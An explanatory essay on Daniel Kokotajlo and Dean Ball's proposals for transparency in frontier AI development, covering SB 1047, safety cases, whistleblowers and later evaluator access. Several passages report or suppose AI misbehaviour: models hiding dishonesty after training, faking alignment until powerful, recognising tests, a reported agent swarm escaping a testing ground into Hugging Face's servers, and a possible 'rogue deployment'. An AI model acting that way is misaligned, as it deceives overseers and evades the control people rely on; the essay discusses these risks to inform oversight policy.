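# Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball's proposals for transparency in frontier AI development

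## Who the authors were and why they agreed in 2024

On October 15, 2024, TIME magazine published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, an opinion article by Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo on what frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, should tell the public about their work. Kokotajlo was a forecaster who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, six months earlier because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. He supported a California bill to regulate frontier developers, while Ball, a policy analyst, had spent much of the year arguing against it. They proposed that developers disclose major new capabilities, model specifications and safety cases, and that employees get whistleblower protection. They argued that the public cannot decide sensibly whether to regulate AI while the companies keep what they know to themselves.

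A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models and for what it will do when they become dangerous. It names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A safety case is a developer's written argument that a particular model will not cause catastrophe. A model specification states how a developer wants its model to behave and which instructions take priority. (Anthropic calls its own a constitution.) OpenAI's version puts the company's instructions first, then those of whoever builds an app on the model, then the user's, as Kokotajlo described it in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a podcast that he and Ball recorded shortly before the November 2024 election. Whistleblower protection makes it illegal to punish employees who report violations or serious risks.

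### Kokotajlo and OpenAI

Kokotajlo became known for *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a more or less fictional history of the following five years. He wrote it in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out, while he was at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk. He started with 2022 and wrote one year at a time, assuming that the earlier years had happened as he described. In his history, chatbots catch on and hype builds through 2023, the United States and China fight over chips, and developers in 2025 care less about bigger models than about letting models work for longer before they answer. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

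Most of this held up when the journalist Clara Collier reviewed it with him five years later, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). His worst miss was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into ideological territories. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. One good forecast is weak evidence that the next will be right, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he got kind of lucky with the exact years. But Ball said on the podcast that he could not easily dismiss warnings of catastrophe from someone with that record.

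Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. In his previous job, he had guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive in 2050. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. By June 2024, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried, he saw a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

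Kokotajlo told Fortune's Sharon Goldman in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that there had been a plan for dealing with this. Companies would study the long-term risks and promise in advance how to react when their models crossed dangerous thresholds, and lawmakers would then use those promises as a template. He gradually stopped believing in the plan. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board meant to review new models, but by his account it rarely slowed anything down. He had also heard that Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, which Microsoft denied at the time. He urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo recalled that Altman said he agreed, but that little changed. Kokotajlo quit in April 2024.

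OpenAI's exit paperwork contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company, and anyone who refused to sign it risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. His equity, the vast majority of his net worth, was worth roughly $1.7 million, or about $2 million according to a TIME profile that September. The news site Vox reported on the agreements, and after an outcry OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard papers and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

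In June Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about risks. The letter had a mixed reception. Platformer pointed out in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press was about the India test, and Microsoft disputed it. Platformer also acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin. Outsiders could not tell whether the employees had little to report or were not free to say more.

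### Ball and the California bill

Ball worked on state and local governance before he worked on AI. He managed a programme on the subject at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, and then became a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, according to his Mercatus staff page, *Dean W. Ball*. He also wrote a newsletter, Hyperdimensional. When State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill SB 1047 in February 2024, Ball responded within the week with *California's Effort to Strangle AI*.

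In that first version, a developer had to determine before training a large model that it could "reasonably exclude" any hazardous capability, such as helping someone to build weapons that cause mass casualties or to do $500 million of damage by attacking critical infrastructure. The developer certified this under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not do so had to adopt a long list of safeguards before training, including the means to shut the model down completely.

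Ball thought that nobody could honestly certify such a thing about a general-purpose tool, especially one that did not exist yet. He showed GPT-4 helping a supposed IT director at a wastewater plant write an email telling staff to reset their passwords. A hacker would need exactly the same email, and the model cannot verify who is asking. He added that Apple could not guarantee that nobody would do serious harm with a future MacBook. He expected the bill to hurt open-source developers most. They release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can run the model and disable its safety features. In an email that the blog Marginal Revolution published that April as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024), he called the bill's scenarios of models breaking the law on their own, or escaping from data centers, "the stuff of science fiction".

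The bill changed a good deal over the summer. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the version reaching Governor Gavin Newsom covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models under their direct control. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that the attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

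None of this persuaded Ball. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, written as the bill neared a final vote, he objected to unelected officials setting vague guidelines and to holding developers responsible for crimes other people commit with their models. He also helped draft a federal bill that would have stopped states from passing such laws, as one of his co-writers announced in the newsletter *From the New World*. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption.

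Kokotajlo backed the bill largely for the information it would bring out. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), sent to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature on August 22, he and his former colleague William Saunders praised it for making developers publish a safety protocol, threatening consequences for companies that misled the public, and protecting employees who went to the attorney general, since employees would be the first to know if a company was doing something seriously unsafe. They argued that OpenAI had already promised to do voluntarily most of what the bill required. OpenAI lobbied against it anyway, which Kokotajlo described to Goldman as "a betrayal of the plan".

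Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, though he did not say how the state would get that evidence from the companies that had it.

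By then, support for the bill had become what Kevin Frazier, a law professor, called on the Lawfare podcast a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community. After the veto, Ball worried that AI regulation might become another left-wing cause, according to a summary by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sat. He and Kokotajlo had meanwhile been talking privately and found that they agreed on a good deal.

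Compared with SB 1047, their article looks like a fairly straightforward compromise. It keeps the published safety documents and whistleblower protections that Kokotajlo had praised in August, and drops the liability and safety certification that Ball had fought. Kokotajlo made a further concession by signing the article in October, because it would accept voluntary commitments in place of law. In August he had told Newsom that the public needed more than voluntary disclosure.

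### The argument they shared

Ball and Kokotajlo's argument in TIME starts from uncertainty about how much AI would matter over the next decade. Some forecasters thought it would matter about as much as word processing had, others compared it to the smartphone or the internet, and still others expected AGI. Ball and Kokotajlo did not try to settle this disagreement. They pointed out that engineers train neural networks instead of programming them, so even the people who build a model can be surprised by what it does.

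Most of the existing evidence is inside a few companies (Ball and Kokotajlo named OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta), which had largely stopped publishing their most advanced research. All of them had said that AI policy should come out of democratic deliberation. The two men replied that the public cannot deliberate about something it knows nothing about, so it might demand foolish laws or fail to act when it should.

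Ball and Kokotajlo's main fear in the article was that a company could build a system of "world-changing capability" more or less in secret. It would be an internal model, which the company had trained and might be using but had not released. Perhaps only the company's own staff and a few officials at the top of the American government would know about it. Ball and Kokotajlo thought this was uncomfortably close to the existing situation and incompatible with a republic. They recommended transparency because it can do less damage than other kinds of regulation if it turns out to be a mistake, and because more people would support it.

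Both men held stronger views about AI than the modest opening suggests. On the podcast, Kokotajlo called 2027 a reasonable guess for AGI. He also expected an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that produces better ones. Ball put more weight on shortages of computing power, but he agreed that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. He said that since August he had become confident enough in short timelines to think they should guide policy, and that automated AI research was "super duper not science fiction". The scenarios he had mocked in April were different, but his views had clearly changed. The argument requires only a serious chance that the two men were right, but a reader who expects AI to matter about as much as word processing has much less reason to worry about what companies are hiding.

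### Different reasons for the same measures

On the podcast, Ball predicted that within four years he would be able to open his laptop and cheaply set 10,000 very intelligent AI agents to work. Kokotajlo doubted it, saying that the agents might well exist, but some joint venture of government, military and industry would control them and Ball would not get to use them. Ball replied that his prediction assumed things would go well. His nightmare was that the CIA, the trading firm Jane Street and the drug maker Moderna would have superintelligence and ordinary people would not. He said this fear was why he had started writing about AI and fought so hard for open source.

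Kokotajlo fears that AI could concentrate power because of how the technology works. A company spends billions of dollars on one training run and gets a system it can copy cheaply, and whoever controls the data center decides what the copies do. If researchers also solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, the person at the top commands a workforce that never refuses an order, which no dictator has ever had. Kokotajlo used to firmly oppose open-source AGI, but he said this worry had recently made him more favorable toward it.

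So they shared the fear. They did not share a view of who should be in charge instead.

Ball doubted that anyone could write good rules in advance for a period of such rapid change. He called the relationship between what a policy intends and what it does "Shakespearean", meaning that rules tend to worsen the problems they were meant to fix. He repeated this point in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought a government could bring about better information, which would improve the incentives of everyone involved, from managers and their staff to legislators. He wanted the companies largely to govern themselves for the next couple of years. He also suspected that regulation would increase the concentration of power he feared, because a company under federal supervision grows close to federal officials and starts to serve American power.

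Kokotajlo wanted the government and the public to take decisions about frontier AI away from the companies. He thought anyone racing to beat competitors would talk themselves into believing that the race is good for humanity and would underestimate the risks, even if they were not unusually bad people, and he did not think the companies' leaders were. Ball found OpenAI and its rivals "pretty responsible actors", though he granted that his hunch about their culture should not decide policy. Kokotajlo said that if lawmakers were to mandate only one thing, it should be transparency, since an informed society could write more competent and more substantial rules later.

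Ball expected disclosure to achieve much of what other people wanted from regulation, while Kokotajlo saw it as preparation for regulation. Their positions recommend the same first step but diverge once disclosure reveals something alarming. Suppose a company publishes a safety case, outside researchers find it hopeless, and the company carries on anyway. The TIME article offers no remedy, because under its terms no regulator would have to approve a safety case. Kokotajlo would want officials to be able to step in, whereas Ball would look first to public pressure and private institutions. They agreed on disclosure as a means and shared one goal, that nobody should be able to build such systems in secret and keep control of them.

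Kokotajlo and Ball disagreed less than their labels suggest. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether outsiders should go into the companies and inspect models during training. Kokotajlo immediately said yes and expected Ball to say no, but Ball wanted independent auditors, outside bodies that check a developer's safety claims or practices. He hoped they would develop privately, much as insurance had developed from merchants' worries about losing ships. He did not trust the government with the job because he thought it would make sure that AGI never said anything offensive but miss the risk that AGI might kill everyone. Kokotajlo agreed that governments had botched many things. He said he was asking for government to do it only because he had not seen a better option, and that he would love somebody to show him one.

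## The four proposals and the first objections

Ball and Kokotajlo wrote in TIME that governments could require each of their four measures or companies could adopt it voluntarily, and that each would help on its own. Ball added on The Cognitive Revolution that perhaps not all four were necessary, but that whistleblower protection was essential regardless.

### Reporting new capabilities

The first measure would require a company to tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, but not to reveal how the model got there. The company's own safety framework determines what counts as major, so a company without a framework would have to publish one. Ball gave the example of Anthropic, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be. If Anthropic became convinced that a model had moved from level 2 to level 3, it would tell the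 public, and people could start preparing for what such models can do.

The AI Safety Institute, then the federal body for testing advanced models, could announce the news without naming the company. Ball did not want to require companies to reveal their methods, because he thought this would hurt national security and American competitiveness and undermine the incentive to do the research. Keeping the company anonymous seems harder to defend than keeping its methods secret. The article named only four leading companies, so rivals could probably guess which one it was, but the public would not know whom to question.

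A bigger weakness is that companies write their own thresholds and decide when they have crossed them. A company could choose very high thresholds or take a long time to conclude that it has crossed one. Ball and Kokotajlo did not answer this objection in the article or on the podcast, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests the objection is serious.

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The researcher Ajeya Cotra explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic meets it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained pace they reached before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says the company had changed the threshold since its previous risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from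 AI, but less than a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

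That same week, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. This is close to what Ball and Kokotajlo had asked for, since the company warned the public about a capability without revealing the methods behind it. However, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, so the public could not tell whether the warning was early or late.

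### Publishing model specifications

The second measure asks companies to write and publish model specifications. Ball and Kokotajlo set no deadline and listed nothing that a company could withhold. They gave three reasons. First, users could tell whether a model's odd behavior was intended, and researchers could collect and study the unintended behavior. Second, outsiders would spot mistakes in the document, much as they find bugs in open-source code. Most importantly, they thought people had a democratic right to know what goals and principles companies are training AI to follow once it is used throughout the economy and government.

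Kokotajlo was especially worried about instructions that users cannot see. When OpenAI's instructions conflict with the user's, the model should follow OpenAI's, and the user may never find out why. His example was Google's Gemini, which had drawn racially diverse Nazis. He blamed its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything, for telling it to add diversity whether or not the user wanted it. Companies also commonly told their models not to reveal these prompts. He found this silly in a chatbot but "terrifying" in an AGI that everybody relies on, because only the few people who wrote its instructions would know its real agenda.

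A published specification does not solve this problem if the company keeps its system prompts secret. Anthropic had published its constitution and Claude's system prompts by October 2024, and OpenAI had published its model spec. No law required either company to do so. Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution in January 2026.

Labenz, the podcast's host, suggested that a company could easily avoid disclosing its specifications by no longer writing them. It could instead train its models to maximize users' thumbs-up ratings and call this more democratic. Ball said he had thought quite a bit about whether disclosure would push companies toward worse research practices, and he doubted it would push them very far. He argued that companies would need a plan for getting models to behave as intended anyway, because that is part of making a good product. He said he was open to hearing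 why he was wrong.

Kokotajlo mostly agreed, but only about the models of the time. He imagined that researchers would one day find a way to keep a model's written reasoning faithful to its actual reasoning, so that people could monitor it. The resulting system, however, would need three times as much computing power to perform as well, and the company would have to choose between safety and a much cheaper product. Ball's reply is convincing as long as safety and commercial interest coincide, but by Kokotajlo's account the public has least to fear during that period.

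### Publishing safety cases

Under the third measure, a company would publish an explanation for each internal model of how the model will pursue the intended goals and obey the intended principles, or at least of why it will not cause a catastrophe. The company could redact sensitive intellectual property, and no regulator would have to approve the document. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted scientists and the public to read it and point out mistakes. They did not say who would check that companies were redacting trade secrets rather than embarrassing information.

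People on Twitter accused Kokotajlo of safety washing for using the term "safety case." As he understood the complaint, safety cases in other industries have to follow strict rules and perhaps put a number on the risk. He admitted that he was asking for less. For GPT-4, he would have accepted a single paragraph explaining that the model was too dumb to take over the world. He expected the public to ask harder questions as models improved, such as how a company knows that its model is not just pretending to be aligned. The company's PR team would get the technical staff to write answers, and the paragraph would eventually grow into many pages of experiments.

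This is rather optimistic, because a PR team that needs an answer may be happy with a vague one. But Kokotajlo was comparing it with what he had seen at OpenAI, where researchers argued about these questions in the cafeteria. Some took his worries seriously, others found them silly, and no outside scientist could join in. He said the closest thing the company had to a technical plan for aligning AGI was an appendix of two or three pages in a research paper, and that basically everyone he talked to thought it probably would not work. He was still glad it existed, because people could criticise it.

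Anthropic now publishes reports much closer to what the critics had in mind. Its August 2026 report spends more than sixty pages on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior. It also lists reasons why it might be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. One section explains how the report covers unreleased models.

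Outside criticism has followed, as Ball and Kokotajlo hoped. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing. However, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version and a private supplement with the survey questions and some internal monitoring results. A scientist with only the public report would have had a harder time finding the same faults.

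### Protecting whistleblowers

For the fourth measure, Ball and Kokotajlo proposed starting from the whistleblower protections in the final version of SB 1047. On the podcast, they agreed that reports should go privately to a government body such as the Justice Department or the AI Safety Institute. Ball did not want the law to protect public leaks, because an employee often cannot prove a claim without revealing intellectual property. Kokotajlo liked the idea of an anonymous hotline.

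Ball saw these protections as the way to enforce the other three measures without government audits. If a company published a safety plan and ignored it, an employee could tell the government. A company could still change its plan, since a lot happens in AI in a year, but it should say so and explain why.

Kokotajlo also wanted employees to be able to get a second opinion on difficult technical decisions. Suppose a company is using a model to automate most of its research and notices that the model is sometimes dishonest. Stopping would let competitors catch up, so someone suggests penalising the model for every dishonest answer the team has found and continuing once no more turn up. This might make the model honest or just better at hiding its dishonesty. Kokotajlo did not think a few people with huge conflicts of interest should make that decision in secret.

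Labenz worried that a company would push out anyone likely to blow the whistle. Ball replied that he was making a bet. He guessed that about 250 people really mattered at these companies, that many of them had high integrity, and that the companies could not do without a lot of them. Kokotajlo thought it was entirely possible that companies would force out potential whistleblowers or exclude them from important decisions. He still supported whistleblower protections because they might work.

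Companies could also withhold information from their own staff. Labenz had heard that employees were learning about research projects only when the projects were almost ready to launch. Ball agreed that companies were becoming more compartmentalised, largely for security, and expected this to continue. He hoped that public documents would help, because employees in San Francisco would hear outsiders discussing them. Those discussions might give employees good ideas, but they would not reveal the company's information to outsiders. Neither man explained how employees could report something they did not know about. If only a few dozen of Ball's 250 people know the important facts, his bet is much less likely to succeed.

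The worry about dismissals came up again in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for an investigation into how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Fortune's Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct,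 but did not disclose specific reasons.

The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said that it had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also warned that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, and asked OpenAI not to make this worse. Kokotajlo had imagined much the same choice two years earlier.

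Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Neither side mentioned a report to the government, so protection for such reports might not have covered the three. Kokotajlo had said on the podcast that a whistleblower "can still be fired", because he cared most about making it legal to speak up. SB 1047 would have gone further and banned retaliation. Whatever the reason for the firings, they count against Ball's bet, because OpenAI was willing to lose Korbak, who had co-written its safety strategy.

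### A model six months before release

To see how the measures differ, suppose a company finds in January that its new model can do most of its researchers' work, which crosses a threshold in its safety framework. The company uses the model internally, then releases it in July.

| Measures in force | What the public learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| Capability reports | Some company, perhaps unnamed, has a model that can do most AI research | January |
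| Model specifications | How the company wants its models to behave, but not that this one exists | Whenever the company publishes a new version, perhaps July |
| Safety cases | The model exists, and why the company thinks it is safe, minus the redactions | Some time before July, since the article set no deadline |
| Whistleblower protection | Nothing directly | Only if an employee reports a problem and the government makes it public |
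| All four | The capability first, then the specification and the safety case | January for the capability, later for the rest |

The capability report contains much less than a safety case, but it has a deadline, whereas the company could withhold the safety case until June. With both, scientists would know in January that a safety case was due and could start asking for it.

Suppose the model fails a test for honesty in February, the team trains the failures away as in Kokotajlo's example, and the published safety case leaves this out. Nothing would look wrong to readers. An employee could report it to the government in March, but the public might still know nothing when the model came out in July. Only some of the company's staff and a few officials would know, which is the arrangement Ball and Kokotajlo had warned about in the article. Private reporting protects trade secrets and gives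 someone outside the company a chance to step in, but it does little for the public debate that the article was supposed to make possible.

### Checks from outside

Labenz liked the proposals but doubted that companies would consistently follow them in good faith, so he wanted mandatory testing by outsiders. Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on the podcast that outsiders should check the companies' work, though they disagreed about who should do it. The four measures in their article don't require outside checks, so the public would mostly have to trust what companies published unless an employee spoke up.

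By late 2026 the leading companies were voluntarily giving some outsiders access. Early that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running autonomously without people knowing (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). The companies had no right to approve the publication (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to their models (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*).

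In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of OpenAI's own employees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR such access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and report their evidence and conclusions.

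Companies can still keep some control over what evaluators publish. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's Risk Report (2026) for METR, Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from its internal report, so they had less to reveal than evaluators with deeper access.

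In September 2026, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was too early to focus on verification and auditing, because an auditor needs a precise claim to check and a reliable way of checking it. She thought companies' claims about losing control of AI were too vague to verify or disprove, and nobody had a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor could also confirm that a company had followed its safety policy without learning whether the policy was any good.

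Cotra wanted companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, since legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately, and these documents rarely have enough detail for anyone to copy a technique and test it. Outside scientists could take part too, and they have less to gain from going fast. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with picking a friendly one. Cotra accepted that some redactions were unavoidable, but she did not think readers should have to trust any evaluator's judgment on hard scientific questions, even METR's.

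Ball and Kokotajlo had asked companies to publish their arguments. Cotra also asked for the data, which is where companies have the most to lose commercially. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers. METR was still allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

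Cotra called this assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. It concluded that AI automation was probably the main reason Anthropic's models were still improving about twice as fast as before. She had not seen the unredacted version, so she had to take that conclusion on trust.

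## Kokotajlo since 2025: from reporting capabilities to opening the research

In April 2025 Kokotajlo published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the research group he runs. In it he returned to the fear behind the TIME article, that a company could build world-changing AI in secret, and asked for much more disclosure to prevent it. He had kept a draft for about a year, so he was probably already working on the argument when he and Ball wrote for TIME.

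### The argument against secrecy

Kokotajlo expects the first company with AGI to hide it for some months while the system automates the company's research and helps build stronger successors. The company's leaders would fear a public backlash and worry that competitors might race harder. Privately, they might also fear being shut down. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

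Only a few dozen people would then be assessing whether the AIs were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Those leaders and officials might have to choose between safety and a cheaper model, as in his podcast example, and they would want to believe that the current model was fine.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is that the AIs are misaligned and nobody in the group realises it. Some alignment failures are easy to notice and fix, but others lead a system to hide the problem. Once AIs are more capable than people and have access to everything, a single hidden failure could be catastrophic. If the AIs turn out to be aligned, the same small group has unprecedented power. Its members might use the AIs to take over the government, or just ask them how to avoid going on trial for earlier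 reckless decisions.

He also expects the company to tell the president about the secret project. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. This is a serious problem for the whistleblower protections in the TIME article, because he and Ball had wanted employees to report privately to the government. Such reports help when a company is deceiving the government, but do little when the government is helping to keep the secret. Kokotajlo recommended the TIME proposals again in the essay, but nearly all his additions would inform people outside government.

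His team had just depicted both outcomes in AI 2027, a scenario in which a company automates AI research and goes from superhuman programmers to superintelligence in about a year. In one ending, misaligned AIs pretend to be obedient until they have enough power to stop, and in the other, a small group keeps control of the AIs and nearly everything else.

### How long companies keep quiet

Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically heard about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He gave no data, and the timeline of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suggests a shorter gap. Anthropic began using an early version internally on February 24, 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of unofficial notes on the company's documentation. The public learned about the model a month later through a data leak, which Fortune (2026) reported on March 26. Anthropic's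 *System Card* (2026), which describes a "striking leap" in test scores, came out on April 7, six weeks after internal use began.

The capability must have existed for some time before February 24, so the true gap was longer than six weeks. One model is also not enough to show what gap is typical. Most people waited much longer to use the capability. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations and released Claude Fable 5, a version for general use, in June, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026). The company had a decent reason for the delay. In a draft announcement that Fortune saw, it said it wanted to give cyber defenders a head start.

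Calendar time may be the wrong measure. If AI doubles the pace of research, as METR found it probably had at Anthropic by October, a company that reports nothing for six weeks leaves as much progress undisclosed as it used to in three months.

### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI would be bad for humanity. He expected announcements to make rivals speed up, and he thought the winner would be whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI most aggressively to seize power. By 2025 he believed rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expected the Chinese government to learn about AGI advances through spying, whether or not the American public knew about them. He pointed out that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

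He had also changed his mind about power. He used to think the best protection was for good people to get to AGI first, but now he thought even good people would be tempted to abuse it. And he decided that he had thought about openness too simply, since a company can tell the public a great deal without giving terrorists the model weights. He added four measures to the TIME proposals:

- Chief executives would publicly promise not to train AGI or run an intelligence explosion in secret, even if they found that they could.
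- Once a model reached a certain score on agreed tests, the company would publish its best internal scores for every capability of interest.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.
- Employees could criticise the company's safety case on social media without asking permission.

The biggest addition is access for researchers, which would let them test how a model behaves. With only a published safety case, they can point out a bad argument but have to trust the company about the model's behavior. Kokotajlo estimated that the measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, though he admitted that the same tiny group would still make the decisions.

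The comparison with the Soviet Union doesn't show what would happen among American companies. A commenter on a forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret* doubted that these companies spied on each other as well as the Soviets had. Internal scores and talkative employees could show competitors which research was worth copying and help them raise money. Another replied that people in the industry basically knew what was happening already, while everyone else could dismiss it as hype because there was no credible source.

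Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* partly supports the reply. It says that employees may hear about some capabilities early, but that the companies do not have much "secret sauce". Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights had been an average of about four months behind the best closed ones. Disclosure could therefore help most followers catch up by a few months, plus whatever lead the companies are hiding.

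### Opening the research

Kokotajlo and five co-authors went much further in July 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends a strategy called Plan A. They wrote it as a history of the future in which the United States and China agree not to let AI automate AI research at full speed, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each country regulates its own companies, but neither trusts the other, so both need a way to check for cheating. The two countries would trace the world's AI chips and move them to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect. The authors think the countries could find 98.5% of the chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

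The deal relies on total research transparency. Nearly all frontier research, including algorithms and code, would become public almost immediately, but model weights would stay secret.

This would require two kinds of data center. Inference data centers would serve customers and run only approved models. Users could send any request, but only verified model outputs could leave, and ordinary conversations would stay about as private as they are today. R&D data centers would do the training and the experiments, and an intelligence explosion would have to happen there. Anyone could buy computing time in an R&D data center and have the same access as the company's researchers, for instance to run experiments on a half-trained model.

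Each R&D data center would sort its information into three databases:

- The opaque internal database holds the weights, the model's internal activity, and some of the training data and settings. Nobody can look inside it, and that includes the company's researchers.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning. Only people on the site can read it directly.
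- The transparent public database records everything that goes in or out, and anyone in the world can read it.

A member of the public could ask for anything in the transparent internal database, or have an AI search it and write a report. The answer would go into the public database. The data center would send out only about 1 megabyte per second, to make it hard for anyone to smuggle out model weights. People would bid for a share of that bandwidth, but everyone could read the results for free.

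At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 11.6 days to copy out a terabyte of weights, even with the entire connection. A thief who could use only 1% of it, hiding the weights among legitimate requests, would need more than three years. The limit gives auditors time to notice a theft, and the thief would have to leave a copy of everything in a public record. But 11.6 days is not long if nobody recognises what is leaving. The limit also doesn't protect the copies in inference data centers, which need a much faster connection to receive new models.

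The limit barely slows the spread of algorithms, because ten megabytes of code would get out in ten seconds. The authors do not want it to slow that spread.

### What would leak

The authors compared their proposal with three alternatives and made a rough guess at how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Proposal | Who could examine the research | Algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
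| Total research transparency | Anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on the site, while everyone else gets redacted reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nobody, because the deal bans large-scale AI research | No estimate, since there would be no new algorithms |

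The authors say that they are not security experts and would like better numbers. If theirs are about right, filtered transparency gains little security for the openness it gives up. Researchers still know the ideas when they go home, so shutting out the public reduces the leak by only 20 percentage points. Algorithmic security reduces it much more, but the rest of the world has to trust the people locked inside.

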